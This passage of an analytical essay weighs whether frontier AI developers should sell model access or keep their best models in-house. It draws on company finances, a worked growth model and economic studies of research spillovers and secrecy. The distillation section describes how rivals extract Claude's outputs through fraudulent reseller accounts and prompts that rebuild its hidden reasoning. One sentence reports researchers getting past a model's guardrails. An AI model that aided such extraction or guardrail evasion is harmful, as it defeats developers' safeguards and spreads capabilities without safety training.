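Selling also makes a developer dependent on continued sales. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Its customers, however, can leave at any time (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). A company with such large commitments can hardly stop selling, even if secrecy has strategic appeal.

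A secretive developer would also struggle to keep its best model to itself and earn its revenue from an older one. According to *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026), about 80 percent of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage, and business customers told Axios that they were avoiding long commitments so that they could switch. When Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, Mowshowitz attributed this partly to its models becoming less useful relative to competitors'. Revenue still rose by about 45 percent in three months, so the penalty was mild, but it would presumably have been harsher if rivals had been selling models a full generation better.

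### Living without sales

Anthropic's savings indicate roughly how long a developer could last on investors' money. At the end of June it had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. Without revenue, it could pay its computing bill for more than three years if the bill stayed at the third quarter's level, or for about 15 months if the bill kept growing fourfold a year. Both figures exclude salaries and other costs. Kokotajlo's estimate of five years is therefore plausible only for a project that stops growing or can raise more money.

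Investors would have trouble preventing such a plan once they had bought their shares. Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters after the share sale, and a trust with no financial interest in the company will choose most of the board. However, new investors can refuse to fund the next round.

Safe Superintelligence is the closest test of whether investors will fund a developer that sells nothing. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 and said that its first product would be superintelligence. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, at a reported valuation of $32 billion. Few companies without a product have ever raised as much. But if Anthropic used two-thirds of its computing for research in the first half of 2026, $3 billion would have paid for only about three months of that research computing. Anthropic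 raised $65 billion in a single round that year, at a valuation of $965 billion (Fiegerman 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*). That round was over twenty times what Safe Superintelligence had raised in total by April 2025.

Sutskever's reputation was also unusual, and his company raised its money when frontier research was much cheaper. A developer without a famous founder might not raise even that much.

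A rich parent company is a more reliable substitute for lost revenue. Google earns most of its money from advertising and owns the data centers where it trains its models. Its parent, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, more than twice Anthropic's current computing bill of about $40 billion a year. But if a bill that size kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach about $640 billion a year after two years, far more than Alphabet's 2024 profit could cover.

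Outsiders cannot tell how much Google's own AI research costs or how much of that its AI sales bring back. Carpinelli and colleagues note that Google and Meta do not disclose the revenues and profits of their AI research units. Because Google has other income, it needs AI revenue less than OpenAI or Anthropic does, but it has so far kept selling access to its Gemini models. It may want the users and their data, or fear that chatbots will take customers from its search engine.

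### A worked example

Whether a seller overtakes a withholder depends on how quickly sales let the seller grow. Suppose two developers start with equal computing power. The withholder uses all its computing power for research and has just enough savings to keep the amount constant. The seller uses half for research and half for customers, and its revenue lets it double its computing power every six months. That is fourfold growth a year, the same rate as Anthropic's spending.

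At first the withholder does twice as much research as the seller. After six months the seller has twice as much computing power as the withholder, so the half it uses for research equals the withholder's total. From then on the seller does more research than the withholder each month, but it still has to make up for the first six months, when it did less.

Let one unit of research be what the starting amount of computing can do in a month. After *t* months the withholder has done *t* units. The seller has done

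½ × (6 / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/6) − 1) units.

| Months since the start | Withholder's accumulated research | Seller's accumulated research |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 6 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 12 | 12 | 13.0 |
| 18 | 18 | 30.3 |
| 24 | 24 | 64.9 |

The withholder's lead peaks at 1.7 months. This happens a little over four months after the start, when the withholder has done as much research as the seller will have done by month six. The seller catches up in accumulated research after about 11 months.

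The result depends on how fast the seller's computing grows and how much of it the seller keeps for research. If its computing doubles only once a year, both break-even times double, to 12 and 22 months. If it instead keeps two-thirds of its computing for research, roughly as Anthropic does, it matches the withholder's monthly research after three and a half months and its accumulated research after less than seven.

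Now suppose that investors, a parent company or a government pay for the withholder to grow as well.

| Growth of the withholder's computing | Seller matches its monthly research after | Seller matches its accumulated research after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 11 months |
| Twofold a year | 12 months | 19 months |
| Threefold a year | 29 months | 38 months |
| Fourfold a year, like the seller's | Never | Never |

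A withholder whose backers can fund growth as fast as the seller's stays ahead indefinitely, because it doesn't use any of its computing to serve customers. Even threefold annual growth keeps it ahead for three years. But if the withholder started with Anthropic's computing bill of $3.3 billion a month, keeping its computing constant would cost about $40 billion a year. Fourfold annual growth would cost about $86 billion in the first year and $343 billion in the second. A large investor might be able to fund the first year, but the second would probably require a government or a group of the world's richest companies.

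The example assumes that neither developer learns from the other. If the withholder picks up half of what the seller discovers without spending any resources, and the seller learns nothing in return, the seller needs about 20 months to overtake it instead of 11. If the withholder's computing stays flat, then, even this much learning only delays the seller. The example also treats research as proportional to computing, which favors the seller. If a few brilliant people matter more than additional chips, the seller's rapid growth in computing will help it less.

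A withholder that needs only a short head start has better prospects. If a decisive breakthrough takes 6 units of research, the withholder reaches it in 6 months and the seller in 7.5. If it takes 24 units, the withholder needs 24 months and the seller just over 16. Under these assumptions, the withholder reaches a goal first only if it is less than about 11 months away.

But a developer can also switch policies, selling for as long as growth is worth more than the computing it gives up, and then withdrawing. In the example, another month of selling takes away half a month's research but adds about 12 percent to the computing available in every remaining month, so selling is worthwhile until a little over four months before the goal. A developer that sells until then and afterwards puts all its computing into research would finish the 24 units in less than 15 months, sooner than either the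 pure seller or the pure withholder.

This is close to Kokotajlo's picture of leading companies that "go quiet", except that the company does so late, after sales have paid for most of its growth. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company with such a plan has a reason to sell for now, and possibly a reason to stop selling when it believes it has nearly succeeded.

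The developer would have to judge well when to stop selling. If it stops because it expects to finish in four months, but the work takes two years, an equal rival that kept selling will have done 2.7 times as much research as the developer over those two years.

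## The case for selling access while hiding the methods

Wei Dai suggested to Kokotajlo that an AI project might not have to choose between secrecy and revenue. A company can sell the use of an invention without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search algorithms. Dai thought an AI project could likewise sell services instead of hardware or software that people could copy, with some controls to stop customers from using the services for AI research.

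Kokotajlo liked the idea of selling access while hiding the methods, and thought any company that could charge for a technology without revealing its secrets would obviously do so. This approach also answers much of Christiano's objection, because sales would fund the project's growth. OpenAI and Anthropic already work roughly this way.

The comparison with search has a weak point, however. An AI developer mostly sells its model's answers, and rivals can use those for distillation.

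### How access becomes a leak

Distillation originally required more than a customer can usually see. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the term to a 2015 paper, in which one model, the student, learned to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the teacher gives "rises" 70 percent and "falls" 30 percent, the student learns to reproduce both figures. Writing *p*(*w*) for the teacher's probability of a word and *q*(*w*) for the student's, training minimizes

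−Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*),

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

A customer typically sees only the word the teacher picked, so a rival minimizes −log *q* for that one word. Over many answers, this has the same effect as training on the full set of probabilities, because the teacher picks "rises" about 70 percent of the time. But each answer contains much less information than the full set, so the rival needs more answers.

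A large distillation campaign has four steps:

1. Get access. Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China, so Chinese developers go through resellers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.
2. Ask about the skill to be copied. The developer sends many thousands of variations on the same kind of task, such as writing code or analyzing data.
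3. Keep the useful answers and discard the rest.
4. Train the student to predict the answers it has been given.

The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which let Claude's grades serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The student then learns from its own attempts instead of imitating the teacher's.

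*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a small academic project of this kind. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

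Commercial campaigns are far larger. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Distillation transfers selected skills, but Reuters notes that it cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, explains that the result depends partly on how many answers the rival can collect and how much computing power it has for training. The rival's model may also pick up a skill without the safety training that restrained the leading model.

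A rival that distills a model does not get the method used to train it, so it learns little about how to build the next one. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who rely too much on distillation could come to depend on other people's breakthroughs. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy chief, argued in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up over time.

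Rivals can also use a model as a research assistant without training on its answers. Dai's controls would have to prevent this too, and developers do try. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI in August 2025, saying that OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch. In January 2026, Anthropic blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor to help train and test its own model. Such controls are hard to enforce when a rival can reach the model through another company's product.

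### How much distillation explains

The US agencies' September 2026 advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Z.AI had allegedly extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies also disputed the $5.6 million training cost that made DeepSeek famous, because it left out the cost of acquiring distilled data. They wrote that the extraction campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker charge than saying the government ordered them.

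Chinese officials had already answered similar accusations. A US official told Reuters that, at talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. The same month, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that there was no evidence that Chinese companies relied on distillation. It pointed out that Chinese models had appeared very soon after American ones, and said that many American companies distilled Chinese models.

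CyberScoop reports that the US agencies acknowledged that distillation is common but objected to its scale and targeting. Borrowing also goes in both directions. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

It is harder to tell how much of China's progress came from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) supports the second view, arguing that answers from frontier models give a new model a very good start in learning to reason, but that Chinese developers would not be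 badly hampered if the supply stopped.

Much of the argument concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled it from Anthropic's Fable, but CyberScoop noted that he did not explain how the government knew. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, replied that it would be almost impossible to train such a strong model on Fable 5 so quickly, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The Information reported that K3 topped a coding leaderboard, ahead of both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A model that only imitated other models would be unlikely to outscore them, but one leaderboard is weak evidence, and Moonshot itself ranked K3 behind both models overall.

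American and Chinese developers both have an interest in how much of China's progress is attributed to distillation. American developers want protection from copying, and Anthropic has also cited distillation to defend export controls on chips, arguing that Chinese progress would look less impressive without distillation. Chinese developers want credit for their own work. A good test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, but only the companies could do that for their best models.

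A developer gives away much of its lead by selling access if distillation explains most of its rivals' progress. If distillation explains little of that progress, selling access does little to help rivals catch up, and withdrawing the model would not gain the developer much time.

Even in the first case, one developer acting alone might achieve little. The agencies accused DeepSeek of distilling Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, so it could lose any one of these and still have three. Lambert adds in *How distillation is used today* that the best openly available models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, which removes the need for access to Claude or GPT. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that Chinese developers would suffer only a temporary setback if American developers shut off access for good. It expects the setback to be worse for independent developers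 than for large technology companies that have plenty of their own data.

### Restricting what customers get

Hiding a model's reasoning is the cheapest restriction because most customers pay for the answer, so the developer keeps nearly all its revenue. It also denies rivals the text they most want to copy, but rivals have found ways to get a substitute. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The Frontier Model Forum describes two other methods: asking a model to criticize and improve a draft chain of thought, and asking it to explain in detail how it grades other models' work. The resulting text may not match the model's hidden reasoning, but a clear explanation is still useful for training.

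Developers can look for such requests and block the accounts that send them. The US agencies also suggested secretly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing it. Just Security argues that companies' technical defenses have so far been too weak to deter Chinese developers.

Delaying a model's release keeps rivals from copying its answers, but the developer earns no revenue from the model in the meantime. Suppose a rival would need six months to match the model through its own research, or four months by distilling it. If the developer sells the model at once, its lead is four months. If it waits two months, the lead is six. Waiting longer adds nothing, because the rival's own research would still match the model at six months. In general, the lead is the smaller of *N* and *D* + *C*, where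 *N* is the time the rival needs by itself, *D* is the delay and *C* is the time the rival needs to distill the model.

So a delay can add at most *N* − *C* to the lead, or two months in this example. If the rival needed 18 months on its own, the developer could gain up to 14 months, but only by going 14 months without selling the model. People who disagree about how much distillation explains are in effect disagreeing about the size of *N* − *C*. In practice, a rival would combine research with distillation and catch up somewhat sooner than the formula implies.

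A developer can also sell a weaker model and keep the stronger one, as one of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected. It keeps its revenue as long as the weaker model remains competitive, and rivals can distill only what that model can do. The protection depends on how the developer weakens the model. A smaller model may lack a skill, whereas guardrails only block a skill the model still has. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon got past the guardrails on Fable, Anthropic's public model, and exposed the hacking capabilities of Mythos, its more restricted one. The US government then temporarily imposed export controls on both.

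### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's first release of Mythos is the best-documented case of a developer giving only selected customers access to its strongest model. Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws and write working attacks on them with little human help. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave large American organizations access to the model for defensive work on their own software and open-source software. The twelve launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself. IBM joined in May, and Anthropic added about 150 other organizations in June.

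Anthropic did not set up Glasswing mainly to make money, and it committed up to $100 million in free usage. It could afford this partly because it kept selling weaker models. It released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing the project, and Opus 4.8 in late May.

Mythos Preview had a large lead on ExploitBench, a US government test of whether models can develop working attacks. It scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 38.1 for Opus 4.8 and 21.4 for Z.AI's GLM-5.2, one of the two strongest Chinese models in the comparison.

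Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, measured what the partners gained. He counted the software flaws that 13 Glasswing firms and 267 Chinese firms publicly disclosed each month from October 2025 to September 2026, about six months on either side of the launch. Chinese firms made a useful comparison group because Anthropic's terms barred them from its models throughout. Mosk estimated

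log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × access,

where *N* is the number of flaws in a firm's products disclosed that month, and access equals one for Glasswing firms once they have the model. The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, such as size, and the month effect removes changes common to all of them. What remains, *β*, is the additional proportional growth at firms with access.

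His estimate of *β* was 0.784, which means disclosures rose about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms. Glasswing firms had been disclosing about 29 flaws a month each, and access added roughly 36. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Flaws credited to the firms' own staff went from about 4 a month to 32, which suggests the model was finding new problems and the firms were not just publishing old reports. When Mosk repeated the analysis with a pretend launch one year earlier, he found no effect.

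The extra disclosures did not help attackers. The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell 0.9 percentage points relative to that of Chinese firms, from a starting level of 1.4 percent. The Glasswing firms also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

The Chinese firms had AI tools too, so the study compares Mythos with weaker models, which is the relevant comparison for a developer deciding whether to withhold its best model. But Anthropic chose the partners, which were much larger than most of the Chinese firms and followed different disclosure rules. Mosk therefore also compared the partners with 26 large firms outside China and found an increase of about 40 percent, though this estimate is less certain. These firms could use the best public American models, which may explain part of the difference between the two estimates. Timing may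 also explain part of it, because the second comparison stops in May, after which some of these firms may have gained access to Mythos, and the effect relative to Chinese firms was smaller in the first two months than later.

The benefit may have been greater than the disclosures indicate. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them not yet public. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms.

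Many independent researchers earn bounties by finding flaws in companies' software. After the launch, those without Mythos stayed in the business but moved to software that Mythos had not yet searched. Researchers who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products.

So exclusive access to a stronger model was valuable, at least for a task that suited the model very well. This makes it more plausible that a developer could benefit from keeping a model for its own research. But finding flaws differs from AI research because a firm can search a great deal of existing code without waiting for expensive training runs. And the study measures what Anthropic's partners gained, not whether Anthropic's lead over other developers grew.

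Glasswing was also not designed to protect that lead. Google, one of Anthropic's closest competitors, had access from the start. The terms of use limited Google to defensive work, but its engineers could still see how well the model performed. Selecting customers reduces the number of people who can distill a frontier model, but the customers willing to pay the most may include companies building their own.

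Mythos's capabilities were also exclusive only briefly. Just over three months after Anthropic announced Glasswing, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Fortune described as a "Mythos-level model" that had arrived months ahead of schedule. Moonshot could not buy access to Mythos, so it had either learned enough from public models, as the US government alleged, or done much of the work itself.

### Products built on an unreleased model

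A developer can also keep its best model in-house and sell products made with it. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that the best policy depends on the competition. If one or two developers are far ahead, they should sell access at a high markup. If several are tied, access becomes cheap, and they should sell products built on their models. A developer with a narrow lead, like OpenAI or Anthropic, might do best to withhold its strongest model and use it to build products that competitors cannot match with older technology.

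Anthropic has already shown that a developer can compete successfully with its own customers. Cursor built its coding tool largely on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic then launched a rival tool, Claude Code. By early 2026, according to Brookings, Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market. But Anthropic still sold Cursor access to its models. Under the policy Big Technology describes, Cursor would have had to compete using a weaker model.

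How much rivals can learn depends on the product. A coding assistant displays a lot of its model's output, so rivals can distill it in much the same way as the model itself. The US agencies accused MiniMax of trying to manipulate Claude Code with hidden instructions. A finished piece of software or the design of a new drug would reveal far less about the model that helped create it.

The main cost is lost revenue from selling model access. Big Technology expects those sales would nearly disappear. Anthropic would have to replace its usage-based income with income from its own products, in one market after another, while still paying for its computing.

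Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has rejected the idea on principle. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he told an interviewer, adding that concentration of power with AI was "a terrifying thing". His statement does not bind OpenAI, but the company also has a commercial reason to keep selling access to its models, since losing that revenue would make it harder to sell shares to the public.

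Rivals may also sell models that are nearly as good. Brookings points out that refusing to supply a competitor works only if the competitor has no other supplier. In early 2026, an app developer that lost access to Anthropic's models could switch to similarly capable ones from OpenAI or Google. If all three refused, it could use a cheap Chinese model. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, estimated an 80 percent chance that a startup seeking the firm's support was using an open-source Chinese model.

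A narrow lead is a problem for Big Technology's argument, because it makes substitutes easier for customers to find. A developer three months ahead would have about three months to build a better product and win customers before rivals could offer one built on an equally good model. It might succeed where customers are slow to switch, as companies often are once they have built a tool into their work. Otherwise, it would have given up sales of its best model for a brief advantage in products.

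## How much rivals gain from a firm's research, and how soon

The argument so far relies on guesses about how much a secretive developer's rivals would learn and how quickly. Economists have estimated both for ordinary companies, mostly American manufacturers. They find that other firms together usually gain more from a firm's research than the firm does, and that rivals in most industries can copy even a major new product within three years.

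### Measuring spillovers

A firm that learns something from a competitor rarely records it, so economists look for spillovers indirectly, in firms' results. If a firm does better after others in its technical field have done more research, a spillover may be the reason.

This requires a way to tell which firms work in the same field. Adam Jaffe proposed one in 1986 that economists still use. The US patent office sorts patents into several hundred technology classes, and Jaffe's measure compares how two firms' patents divide among them. If *T*(*i*, *k*) is the share of firm *i*'s patents that fall in class *k*, the closeness of firms *i* and *j* is

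*w*(*i*, *j*) = Σ *T*(*i*, *k*) *T*(*j*, *k*) / √[Σ *T*(*i*, *k*)² × Σ *T*(*j*, *k*)²],

where each sum runs over all the classes. Two firms with the same mix of patents score 1, and two firms with no class in common score 0. If half of one firm's patents are for chips and half for software, while another firm patents only chips, their closeness is about 0.71.

A firm's spillover pool is the research of all other firms, weighted by closeness:

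*S*(*i*, *t*) = Σ *w*(*i*, *j*) × *G*(*j*, *t*),

where *G*(*j*, *t*) is the stock of research that firm *j* has built up by year *t*, and the sum runs over every firm except *i*. If the chip firm has a research stock of $1 billion, it adds about $710 million to the other firm's pool. A drug company with no patents in either class adds nothing.

This pool leaves out competition. A rival's research may give a firm useful ideas, but it may also produce a better product that takes the firm's customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by adding a second pool. They built it in the same way, but measured closeness by how firms' sales divide among industries. Two firms can be close on one measure and far apart on the other, so each effect can be estimated with the other held constant.

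Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis on 1,985 companies listed on US stock markets, using financial data up to 2015. The original study had covered 705 companies up to 2001.

Both studies had to account for the possibility that firms in the same field do well together for reasons other than spillovers. A surge in demand for computers, for example, would raise every computer maker's research and sales, even if none of them learned anything from the others. The economists therefore used changes in tax credits for research, and used the addresses on patents to find where each firm's inventors worked. When a state makes research cheaper, firms with laboratories there do more of it, and the spillover pools of similar firms elsewhere grow for a reason unrelated to demand for their products. If those firms then do better,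 spillovers are the likely cause.

### Help and harm from the same research

Lucking and colleagues found that when a firm's technology pool was 10 percent larger, it produced about 2.3 percent more with the same labor, capital and research of its own. The figure was 2.8 percent when they used only the variation that came from tax credits. Research by firms that sold similar products had no measurable effect on productivity.

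However, a 10 percent larger pool of competitors' research lowered a firm's market value by about 0.8 percent, while a 10 percent larger technology pool raised it by about 3 percent. The drop is what one would expect if competitors' research takes customers from a firm without making it any worse at its work. Bloom and colleagues found this rivalry strongest in drugs, where companies often develop close substitutes for one another's products.

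Frontier AI developers use similar methods and sell to similar customers, so each one's research should both help and harm the others. It is unclear from the estimates which effect is larger. In the sample, the average firm's technology pool was about twice the size of its product-market pool, so extra research by a close competitor that enlarged the technology pool by 10 percent would enlarge the product-market pool by about 20 percent. On the main estimates, this would raise the firm's value by about 1.5 percent. But when only tax credits are used, the estimated benefit of the technology pool is two-thirds smaller, and the firm's value would fall by about 0.6 percent.

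Lucking and colleagues also estimated who benefits from an extra $100 of research:

- The firm itself produces about $3.50 more each year.
- It also gains about $10 a year in business taken from competitors.
- Other firms together produce about $54 more each year.

The first two amounts make up the firm's private return of 13.6 percent. The social return of 57.7 percent combines the first and third. It leaves out the second because business that moves from one firm to another adds nothing to total output. In the earlier study, the private return was 20.7 percent and the social return 55 percent. Both calculations treat all firms as alike and assume that half of the value a firm loses to competitors' research comes from lower output and half from lower prices, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But other firms' gains come to about four times the private return in the later study and a little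 over twice in the earlier one.

In the later study, about three-quarters of the private return comes from winning business. A developer that stops selling its models gives up that part, at least until it sells something else. This supports Christiano's view that withholding is expensive.

The large gains to other firms suggest that a firm has a lot to withhold, but they do not show how much of the $54 it could have kept from others by trying harder. The firms in these studies already kept many secrets, so the estimates measure what others gained despite normal secrecy. The studies did not compare secretive firms with open ones.

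These gains are spread over many companies, some of which sell entirely different products, rather than going mostly to the firm's nearest rival. A developer trying to protect its lead would care mainly about the small share that goes to its two or three closest rivals. That share may be larger in AI than in other industries, because frontier developers work on such similar problems. Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms' research benefited others less because those firms tended to work in technological niches, which is not true of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

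Lucking and colleagues found that spillovers had been broadly stable for thirty years. The main exception was the decade around the dot-com boom, when the technology pool's effect on market value was almost 50% larger than in the late 1980s. Its effect on productivity rose only slightly, so they attributed most of the change to investors' enthusiasm for technology companies. This is a reason not to infer too much about spillovers from AI companies' share prices today.

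### How soon rivals find out

The spillover estimates contain little information about timing. The best evidence on timing comes from asking companies. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year.

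Rivals then had to make their own versions. In *R&D and Innovation*, Mansfield (1984) summarized his study with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, an imitator spent about 65 percent as much as the innovator and took about 70 percent as long. The costs included research, factories, equipment and initial marketing, and the time ran from the start of the imitator's research to its product's launch. Patents did not prevent much of this imitation, as rivals copied about 60 percent of the patented products within four years.

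These figures show how much a lead can depend on when a rival starts. Suppose the leader needs *T* months to develop a product, and a rival starts *s* months after the leader and takes 70 percent as long. The leader's time lead is then

*s* + 0.7*T* − *T* = *s* − 0.3*T*.

If the project takes three years and the rival hears about it after 15 months, the rival finishes only about 4 months behind. If the rival hears nothing until the leader launches the product, it finishes about 25 months behind. In this example, hiding the project's existence can therefore extend the lead by up to 21 months. The true figure is probably smaller, because a rival that starts before there is a finished product has less to copy and may take longer.

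The same formula gives a much shorter lead when development is fast. If a model takes six months to develop and a rival starts when that model is released, the lead is about four months.

A developer that also hides its finished model might do better. Suppose research speeds up tenfold, so that a three-year project takes less than four months, but news of it still takes 15 months to leak. The rival then finishes about 14 months behind, compared with 4 months when research was slow. This is a version of Kokotajlo's argument that faster research favors secrecy if leaks do not speed up too. But the argument fails if the rival makes the discovery itself during those 15 months, which faster research makes more likely.

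A much larger survey, reported in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987), found similar times for copying. It covered 650 research executives in 130 US manufacturing industries. *Innovation versus Imitation* (Harabi, 1991) estimated copying times in Switzerland. The US figures below are for products, while the Swiss figures combine products and processes.

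| Type of innovation | US industries in which copying typically takes a year or less | Median time to copy in Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 6 percent | 24 months |
| Major, unpatented | 19 percent | 16 months |
| Typical, patented | 34 percent | 18 months |
| Typical, unpatented | 66 percent | 10 months |

Executives in the American survey most often said that copying a major unpatented product would take a rival one to three years and 51 to 75 percent of the innovator's research cost. Mansfield's average of 65 percent falls within that range, although his figure also included factories and marketing. The executives thought that only three to five firms in a typical industry could copy a major innovation, so much of what leaked was probably of little use to anyone else.

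These times are long for AI, where Kimi K3 followed Mythos by about three months. Most manufacturers also have to build or refit a factory before they can sell a copy. An AI developer needs a lot of computing power instead, but it can use the same chips to train many models.

### Secrecy, head starts and patents

Levin and colleagues also asked the executives to rate how well each method protected the advantage a firm got from an innovation, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, asked managers of 1,478 research laboratories in 1994 what share of recent innovations each method had effectively protected.

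| Method | 1983 rating: processes | 1983 rating: products | 1994 share: processes | 1994 share: products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head start | 5.1 | 5.4 | 38 percent | 53 percent |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 | 51 percent | 51 percent |
| Sales and service | 4.6 | 5.6 | 31 percent | 43 percent |
| Patents | 3.5 | 4.3 | 23 percent | 35 percent |

In 1983 executives considered secrecy more useful for processes than for products. A firm can hide what happens in its factory, but rivals can buy its product and take it apart. The same reasoning favors selling access to a model while hiding how it was trained. The training method is the process, and the model's answers are the product, which rivals can learn from through distillation.

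By 1994 secrecy had become much more important for products too. Cohen and colleagues compared large firms' answers in 33 industries that both surveys covered. Secrecy ranked among the top two methods of protecting products in none of these industries in 1983 and in 24 of them in 1994. For processes, the number rose from 12 to 31. They did not know why secrecy had become more important. The two surveys used different scales, which might explain part of the change, but a government survey in 1995 also found secrecy close behind head starts and well ahead of patents.

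The usefulness of secrecy varies by country and industry. Japanese managers who answered the same questions at about the same time rated it the least effective of the major methods of protection, and patents among the most effective. In the United States, managers said secrecy protected about 60 percent of new products in semiconductors but only 44 percent in computers, where a head start was the leading method. All these figures are managers' opinions, and they count a trivial innovation the same as a breakthrough.

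Both surveys suggest that being first matters a great deal even when copying is easy. Levin and colleagues found almost no relationship between how valuable a head start is in an industry and how long copying takes or how much it costs. A firm can win customers and gain experience before its rivals arrive, and keep some of the advantage afterwards.

They also found that in industries where head starts protected products best, good sales and service tended to protect them well too. For products, secrecy was not strongly linked to either, but for processes it went together with head starts. Cohen and colleagues similarly found that head starts went with strong sales, service and manufacturing, whereas secrecy was usually a separate strategy. These are correlations between managers' ratings, and the result for secrecy changed somewhat with the method of analysis. Still, Christiano's view that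 selling keeps a firm ahead fits them at least as well as the view that secrecy does.

A communications equipment maker told Cohen and colleagues that "one advantage of secrecy is it is cheap." Secrecy was cheap because the company could still sell its equipment while keeping the technology secret. An AI developer that hides only its training methods is in much the same position.

### What publishing gives away

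A firm has to publish a description of its invention to get a patent, so patents offer some evidence of how much disclosure harms a firm. Levin and colleagues found that patents usually made copying slower and more expensive. But for some kinds of innovation, as many as 14 industries reported the opposite, and unusually many of these also complained that patent documents revealed too much. In 1994 about a quarter of the laboratories that had recently decided against patenting an invention gave disclosure as their most important reason.

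On the whole, though, executives did not regard published information as rivals' best source. Levin and colleagues asked them how effective different ways of learning about a competitor's new product were, again on a scale of 1 to 7:

| Way of learning about a rival's product | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Doing independent research | 5.0 |
| Taking the product apart | 4.8 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.6 |
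| Hiring the rival's researchers | 4.1 |
| Reading publications or attending technical meetings | 4.1 |
| Reading patents | 4.0 |
| Talking to the rival's employees | 3.6 |

A developer that stops publishing would block only one of the weaker channels through which rivals learn. Withdrawing its product would also block one of the strongest, since rivals could no longer examine it. Neither step would stop rivals from doing their own research, the channel executives rated highest. These ratings are averages, though, and in about a third of industries, hiring and conversation were the best ways to learn about a rival's processes.

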